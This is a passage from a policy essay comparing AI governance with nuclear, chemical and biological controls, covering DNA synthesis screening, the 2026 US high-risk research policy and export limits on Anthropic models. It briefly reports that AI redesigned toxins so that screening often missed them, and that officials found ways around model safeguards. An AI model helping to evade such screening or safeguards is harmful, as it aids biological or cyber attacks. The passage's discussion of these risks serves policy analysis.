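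Tighter rules also hampered research a good deal. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University estimated in 2010 that each paper on anthrax or Ebola took two to five times as much funding after the 2002 law as before it, though some of that increase may have come from a surge in biodefence funding rather than from the rules. Some institutions gave up their collections altogether. Iowa State University destroyed its anthrax cultures in October 2001 to avoid having to guard them.

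### Listing names or listing effects

A list of organisms works only if the danger is confined to the organisms it names. In 2018 Canadian scientists reported rebuilding horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA. Horsepox was not a select agent. Guerra (2026) points out in *Newly created viruses are a warning* that scientists have since shown that AI can help produce novel viruses, which can't be on any list of known organisms.

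Synthetic cells blur the classes further because they range from mixtures of molecules that cannot reproduce to systems with a full genome. Tucholski (2026), in *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells*, argues that rules triggered by an organism or a DNA sequence no longer fit such systems well. She proposes that regulators consider a system's properties, its intended use and where people will use it.

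American rules on risky research have moved in this direction. A 2012 policy covered seven types of experiment on 15 named agents. In October 2014, after that year's accidents, the government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and from 2017 it reviewed such projects case by case. A new policy in July 2026 replaced the limited list of pathogens with a test based on the possible consequences of the research (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*).

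The test has two parts. According to the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the government will not fund research on any biological agent if the research:

- could have significant negative consequences for society, and
- aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making the agent spread more easily, helping it resist treatment or vaccines, or bringing back an extinct one.

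Research that might meet this definition has to go to a new independent review body, which should give its recommendation within 90 days where practicable. The body can also audit up to a quarter of scientists' statements that their work does not qualify. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

Horsepox would now fall under the rule against reviving extinct agents without being listed. But scientists have to predict whether the policy will cover their own experiments. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, as saying that the policy could prove too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, expected it to discourage all research on infectious disease.

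The pause that preceded the policy gives some support to the second worry. It stopped 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Those projects stay suspended until the funding agencies finish their guidance. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology prefers investment in safe laboratories and training to a ban, which could hinder the response to future outbreaks.

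The policy has two gaps. It covers only federally funded research, although an official working group will look at private work. It also does not cover purely computational research, including software that designs new biological agents, unless a foreign country or institution of concern is involved. The rules apply once someone proposes to make such an agent in a laboratory, so any earlier control would have to come from AI law.

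### Screening orders for DNA

Laboratories can buy DNA made to order, or print it themselves on a benchtop machine. Suppliers screen orders by comparing each sequence with a database of dangerous ones and checking who the customer is. This screening corresponds roughly to controls on centrifuges in nuclear law, because both guard the step between a design and a physical threat. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI and cheaper synthesis are making that step possible for people outside state weapons programmes.

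Screening was voluntary for most of its history. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces it from federal guidance in 2010, through industry standards updated in 2017, to a Biden-era order that made screening a condition of research funding. The resulting framework, described on the government web page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (ASPR), came out in April 2024. It initially covered mainly sequences from regulated organisms. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, it was due to expand in October 2026 to sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, whatever organism they came from. President Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025, so the expansion did not happen as planned.

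The replacement appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), sets out the terms. Anyone with federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA, verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New machines must run only jobs that an approved screening program has authorised. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the programs and maintain the list of dangerous sequences. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

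The 50-letter minimum is itself a threshold, and it cannot be very low because short sequences often match by chance. DNA has four letters, so a sequence of n letters has 4ⁿ possible versions, or about a million for ten letters. The genome of the harmless gut bacterium *E. coli* has 4.6 million letters, so any given ten-letter sequence would appear there about four times by chance. A screener that looked for matches that short would flag almost everything. Fifty letters have about 10³⁰ possible versions, which makes an accidental match very unlikely.

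Controls that apply only above a minimum leave smaller amounts uncovered. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*, describes a warning from Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that a buyer could split a DNA order among suppliers. An AI developer could similarly split a training run among cloud companies. The remedy is for suppliers to share records, and the new policy's central reporting is a start. Gronvall adds that the rules do not cover the many benchtop machines already in use, and Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that NIST will get enough money for its new duties.

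Screening by sequence can also miss a threat whose sequence is unfamiliar. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* makes this point about variants designed by AI. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening programs often missed them. The updated programs caught about 97 percent of the versions most likely to work. This quick repair was possible because only a few programs needed updating and their makers cooperated.

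The largest gap is that privately funded buyers are exempt. NTI wants Congress to merge two existing bills into one law covering every supplier in the American market, with binding rules within a year and a review every two years. In June, GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), signed by scientists, technologists and former White House officials, also called for mandatory screening, and NTI says major American DNA companies have endorsed legislation. Responsible suppliers currently pay for checks that their competitors can skip. Anthropic made the same complaint about pausing alone.

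The European Commission has also put screening into a biotechnology bill, and Britain has said it will consider making screening mandatory, according to the advocacy group ARI (2026). Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects screening to spread more through access to the American market than through diplomacy, because foreign suppliers will want American customers. The same incentive could work for AI models sold as a service, but it would not affect a developer that gives its weights away.

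### How a new threat gets onto a list

The speed of a list depends mostly on who has to agree to change it.

| Control | Who can add a threat | Example | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical schedules | Treaty members, after a proposal that any of them can delay by objecting | Novichok agents | 27 months after Salisbury, 12 years after the formulas appeared in print |
| EU limits on explosive ingredients | Parliament and governments, through a new law; the Commission can adjust existing limits itself | The 2019 regulation | Almost three years from proposal to application |
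| Select agents | Two US government departments, by issuing a rule | The 1918 influenza virus | Two weeks after scientists announced they had rebuilt it |
| Select agents | The same departments | The first SARS virus | More than nine years after the 2003 outbreak |

The treaty's procedure is slow even when everyone agrees. The OPCW's staff have 60 days to study a proposal, its executive council has 90, and members then have another 90 to object. The change takes effect 180 days after that, for a total of 420 days. American officials can skip most such steps in an emergency, as they did for the 1918 virus, but the SARS case shows that they do not always act quickly even when they can.

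An open-weight model nearly matched Claude Mythos Preview at hacking in less than five months. Of the procedures in the table, only the American emergency rule would have been quick enough to list that ability before anyone could download a model that had it. A definition based on effects, like the one in the July 2026 research policy, avoids the wait for a listing. But reviewers may need 90 days for each project, and scientists may not know until then whether the ban applies to them.

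## Does the comparison fail because AI is a general technology?

The generality of AI is a good reason not to put all of it on one scale, but it doesn't rule out grading. Nuclear technology has ordinary uses too, and grading is meant to leave those mostly alone. Critics of the nuclear comparison raise other objections, some of them stronger than the one about generality: AI has no clear line between peaceful and military use, its value rises gradually, private companies hold it, and a strict top level would be unfair to everyone kept out of it.

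### Rules on uses instead of models

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) points out that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy and that nuclear technology matters in world politics mainly because of bombs. AI has uses in almost every industry and is not itself a weapon. The paper argues that work on an "IAEA for AI" takes time away from better options, such as strengthening the bodies that already oversee aviation, medicines and other fields.

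The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel compares AI to industrialisation in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*. Factories made aerial bombing and chemical weapons possible, but free countries restricted particular weapons rather than giving the government control of every factory. Patel would likewise ban destructive uses of AI, such as launching cyberattacks, and pass laws against government abuse of it.

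Patel's example of mass surveillance supports this well. The United States has about 100 million surveillance cameras. If a model processed one frame from each camera every ten seconds, at 1,000 tokens a frame and $0.10 per million tokens, watching all of them would cost about $30 billion a year. Patel expects that price to fall tenfold each year. The model in this example is cheap and ordinary, so no capability threshold would stop the surveillance, but a law against that use could. Nuclear grades have a similar gap. A dirty bomb needs only a radioactive source from a hospital or factory, and governments regulate those sources under a separate scheme.

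But rules on uses are not enough by themselves. Breaking into computer networks is already a crime almost everywhere, and punishment deters only people who expect to be caught. Governments therefore also restrict some of the means of committing crimes. For example, the European Union limits who can buy strong hydrogen peroxide because it can be used to make bombs, even though bombing people is already illegal.

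The alternatives Horowitz prefers also include grading. One model he names, the US Food and Drug Administration, sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Most devices in the lowest class need no review before sale, while those in the highest generally need full approval. Grading lets the agency regulate devices as different as bandages and pacemakers under one system.

Horowitz also argues that AI is only one of several things that could make weapons easier to build. Having more physics PhDs is another, and governments don't regulate degrees as they do weapons. But they do regulate degrees a little; Britain, for example, requires many foreign postgraduates in sensitive subjects to get official clearance before they start. A model that could teach the same skills would also reach far more people than a university can.

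AI's generality does affect what should trigger controls. A rule triggered by general ability would burden translators and accountants because of what the same model could do for a hacker. Controls can instead target a specific dangerous ability and leave the rest of the model open, as Anthropic tries to do with Fable's safeguards.

### Was the nuclear line ever hard?

In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue that nuclear technology has "hard lines between peaceful and military use" and AI has none. A country can run a power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium. The United States relies on this separation in its nuclear energy agreements with nearly 50 countries. But an AI system that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

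The historian Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, replies that people also drew the lines in nuclear control. She writes that most proliferation crises were disputes about where the line was, and that states adopted the controls they could agree on, which were not always the most foolproof.

Even nuclear explosions once counted as a peaceful technology. The United States and the Soviet Union both tried using them to dig canals and reservoirs and to free natural gas, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty promises to share the benefits. India called its 1974 test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". Submarine fuel is also hard to classify. American submarines run on weapons-grade uranium, and a country without nuclear weapons may remove material from ordinary inspection to fuel its submarines, because the treaty bans nuclear explosives but not every military use.

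Röhrlich's reply shows that governments can agree on a line that doesn't exist in nature. But the people who negotiated the nuclear lines could base them partly on physics, since reactors could run on uranium enriched to 5 percent and bombs needed far higher enrichment. Hacking has no such gap, because finding a flaw takes the same skill whether the user wants to repair it or exploit it. Drawing a line is somewhat easier in biology. Most biologists never need help making a virus spread faster, so a model could refuse such requests with little effect on ordinary research.

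Klyman and Piliero still suggest tiers for AI laboratories "of concern", borrowing from the control of biological weapons, but they mainly want countries to agree on conduct. Their models include the American-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, which restricts how ships behave rather than the ships themselves, and a 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property by hacking. An agreement of this kind can last longer than one tied to a particular technology, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the hacking pledge. Klyman and Piliero also propose that countries notify each other of large training runs, which would require a definition of "large".

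### Drawing a line on a continuous scale

A country's first nuclear weapon changes its position at once, even if the weapon is crude. Horowitz contrasts this with AI, whose value rises gradually with performance, as with engines and aircraft carriers. He accepts that superintelligence might one day give its creator a lasting advantage, but considers the idea unproven.

The contrast is real but slightly overstated. Iran gained bargaining power from enriched uranium without building a bomb, and uranium's properties do not change abruptly at 20 percent enrichment. The law also often sets limits on risks that rise continuously. Road safety researchers often estimate that deaths rise with roughly the fourth power of average speed. By that estimate, an increase from 50 to 51 km an hour raises deaths by about 8 percent, and an increase from 50 to 55 raises them by 46 percent. The risk does not jump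 at 50, so a town that set its limit at 48 would not be making a mistake, though one that set it at 150 would.

There are reasons to draw such a line in roughly one place, even though its exact position is a matter of choice. Suppose that strict rules would prevent 1 unit of harm at ability level 1, and that this amount doubles with each level, reaching 128 units at level 8. Suppose also that applying the rules imposes a burden equal to 20 units of harm at any level. The rules are then worth having from level 6, where they prevent 32 units of harm.

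| Strict rules begin at | Loss compared with the best line |
|---|---|
| Level 3 | 32 units |
| Level 5 | 4 units |
| Level 6 | None |
| Level 7 | 12 units |
| Level 9 | 164 units |

The numbers are invented, and they assume equally many models at each level. With more models at the low levels, a line set too low would cost more. But whenever harm grows faster than the cost of preventing it, a small error in placing the line still does little damage, and a line set far too high does much more damage than one set equally far too low.

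Gradual improvement can also produce sudden changes in what a model can accomplish. If an attack has 20 steps and a model succeeds at each one 90 percent of the time, it completes the whole attack in 12 percent of attempts. If it succeeds at each step 99 percent of the time, it completes the attack in 82 percent of attempts. These figures assume that the steps are independent and that the model can't retry a failed step. This effect may help explain why one model never got through the UK's Zero Energy test and its successors always did.

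Horowitz's point is stronger as an objection to copying the aim of nuclear controls. A country kept just short of a bomb gets almost none of the military value of having one, but a country whose AI is 10 percent worse than the best still gets most of the benefit. A limit on AI capabilities can delay a capability or keep it from criminals for a while, but it is unlikely to create a lasting division between countries that have the capability and countries that don't.

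*Today's AI Threat*, an article from CISAC, Stanford University's security studies centre, objects to all-or-nothing thinking in general. It compares AI to a nuclear winter, whose effects would spread through connected systems, and points to disinformation and polarisation as harms that are already happening. A capability threshold would do little about those harms, because they come from millions of ordinary uses and a model does not have to be especially capable to contribute to them.

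### Private companies and public release

Governments held most of the dangerous technology when they designed the nuclear system in the 1950s, but AI belongs mainly to companies. In 2023, companies built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two, according to Klyman and Piliero.

*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) compares the heads of AI companies to the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. Each executive can decide to release a model that other people might use to harm millions. Gibbons quotes a *Foreign Affairs* essay which argues that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of such a general and improvable capability.

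Private ownership alone doesn't prevent graded controls. Congress ended the American government's monopoly on nuclear technology in 1954, and two privately owned fuel plants, in Tennessee and Virginia, now hold bomb-grade uranium under federal licence. Nuclear law also has other tools for dealing with companies, and the works that Hatz reviews suggest borrowing at least two of them for AI. One is to make the operator liable for an accident, usually up to a limit, and require insurance. The other is to make a developer show in advance that its risks are below a set level, so that regulators don't have to prove the danger.

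Public release is a more serious difference. A fuel plant sells only to a few licensed customers, so nuclear law has no rule for a company that wants to give everyone its most dangerous product. AI needs such a rule, and it has to apply before release because nobody can recall copied weights. Gibbons notes that some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to approve a launch, and that members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to strike first. The MONITOR Act would apply the same idea to AI companies by requiring government approval for the most dangerous models, so that a chief executive could not decide alone.

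That solution worries Dwarkesh Patel, because it would give the government power over a technology that he expects to do most of the country's work. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. To do so, it used a legal power meant to keep parts from the Chinese company Huawei out of military equipment. Patel fears that officials could stretch terms such as "catastrophic risk" just as far, for example by calling a model manipulative because it criticised the president's tariffs.

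His fear is reasonable, but it is mainly an argument against vague rules. An official who dislikes a fuel company cannot classify its 3 percent uranium as Category I. The more an AI grade depends on published tests, the less room officials have for that sort of abuse, and a right of appeal to a court would leave them even less. Patel also accepts that his case depends on competition. He agrees that if a single company could build overwhelming military AI, the AI should not stay in private hands.

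### What Baruch offered

Forbidding the top level divides countries into haves and have-nots unless the haves give it up too. The United States offered to do that in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. An American government study, the Acheson-Lilienthal report, had already proposed a simple form of grading that divided nuclear work into dangerous and safe activities. Under its plan, an international authority would carry out the dangerous ones, such as enriching uranium, and countries could do the safe ones under licence.

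In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented a stricter version to the United Nations. Under the Baruch Plan, no country could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

Hatz describes two studies of why the plan failed. One concludes that the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and that rivals will never see such proposals as fair. The other also blames the start of the Cold War, excessive secrecy, domestic politics and governments' reluctance to give up sovereignty. The Soviet Union was already working on a bomb, so a fairer offer might well have failed too.

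An AI agreement would face the same dispute about who gives something up first. China would have little reason to sign if it had to stop at its current level while American companies kept stronger models. The draft treaty from MIRI's researchers would ban large new training runs for both countries, which is fairer. But people could keep using existing models, so whoever was ahead at the time would stay ahead.

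### What the other countries got from the treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded with a less ambitious deal. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons, and the other members promised never to get any. In return, those members kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promised to negotiate towards disarmament. According to a study in Hatz's review, this became possible only when the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons.

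The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted despite being unpopular. India never signed it and called it discriminatory. None of the five nuclear-weapon states it recognises has disarmed, although the world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. Nearly every country joined anyway, partly because each gained from its neighbours' promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. Countries without access to the top level of AI would need a comparable benefit to accept a similar arrangement.

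| What treaty members without the bomb receive | What AI could offer | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Access to peaceful technology | Guaranteed use of models below the line, and of chips to run them | The most useful models may be above the line |
| Neighbours that also give up the bomb | Rivals and criminals that also lack the restricted models | Ends once anyone publishes similar weights |
| A promise of disarmament | Limits on what the leading countries build or use | Hard to enforce, as with the nuclear promise |
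| A reserve of fuel | Access that no single government can switch off | The servers have to be in some country |

The IAEA has kept a fuel reserve in Kazakhstan since 2019. It holds roughly enough low-enriched uranium to load one large reactor, for a country whose supplier has cut it off. Some AI proposals contain similar offers. Hatz describes "Chips for Peace", a plan modelled on Eisenhower's speech. Its members would regulate their own advanced AI, share its benefits widely and restrict supplies to countries that stayed outside.

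Demand for such an arrangement is likely to grow. In *The AI Divide*, Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026) expect the United States and China to control the future of AI and warn that competition between the two could leave most countries behind. Countries that cannot build the best models need someone else's permission to use them, and in June 2026 the American government showed how quickly it could withdraw that permission.

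### When defenders lose access

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Within days, the Commerce Department ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from both models. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the order disproportionate and disabled the models worldwide, including for Americans.

*US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that officials had found ways around the models' safeguards. If so, the government had a legitimate concern. But the department lifted the order around 1 July, and *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the department had never explained its reasons to Anthropic. Patel warns about this kind of unexplained power.

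A nuclear power station can usually run for a year or more on the fuel already in its reactor if its supplier stops deliveries, but a customer of a hosted AI model loses the model as soon as the provider cuts off access. Cutting off access also does more harm in AI because defenders need the restricted abilities. A stoppage of two and a half weeks would delay the discovery of more than 1,000 software flaws, at the average rate Project Glasswing's participants found them.

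Nationality is also a poor guide to who is dangerous. A hospital in Japan and one in Ohio may run the same software, and if the Japanese hospital's security team finds a flaw, that discovery can help protect both. *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (Sherman, 2026) adds that export controls have worked far worse on software and data than on physical goods.

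A fairer system would vet foreign defenders by the same standard as American ones and give them access through servers the developer controls. Countries that still could not get access should at least receive the repairs early. They would still depend on a foreign company but would be less exposed to attack, and sharing the repairs early would cost the company fairly little.

### Which objections defeat grading?

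Of these arguments, only the one about scarcity could defeat grading itself. AI Frontiers' article compares the nuclear system to an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that nobody can get elsewhere. Once anyone can download a model with a given ability, grading cannot keep that ability scarce. But abilities become available this way one at a time, and governments can still grade models that are ahead of the downloadable ones.

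The objections about military use and gradual value rule out closely copying the nuclear system, which mostly tries to permanently refuse bomb-grade material to countries that lack it. In AI, many legitimate users need the highest level of capability and any lead is temporary, so permanent refusal would do a lot of harm and achieve little. Temporary limits that exempt users who pass a check avoid most of that problem.

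AI's generality, its private ownership and the unfairness of denying access are reasons to draw the lines differently. Because AI is general, it needs separate lines for hacking, biology and other dangers. Someone outside the company should make a decision before release, since AI is privately owned. The fairness objection is strongest between countries, because those denied access can refuse to cooperate. It is weaker within a country, where the same law and courts apply to every company, which is one reason to start with national rules. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, also argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks.
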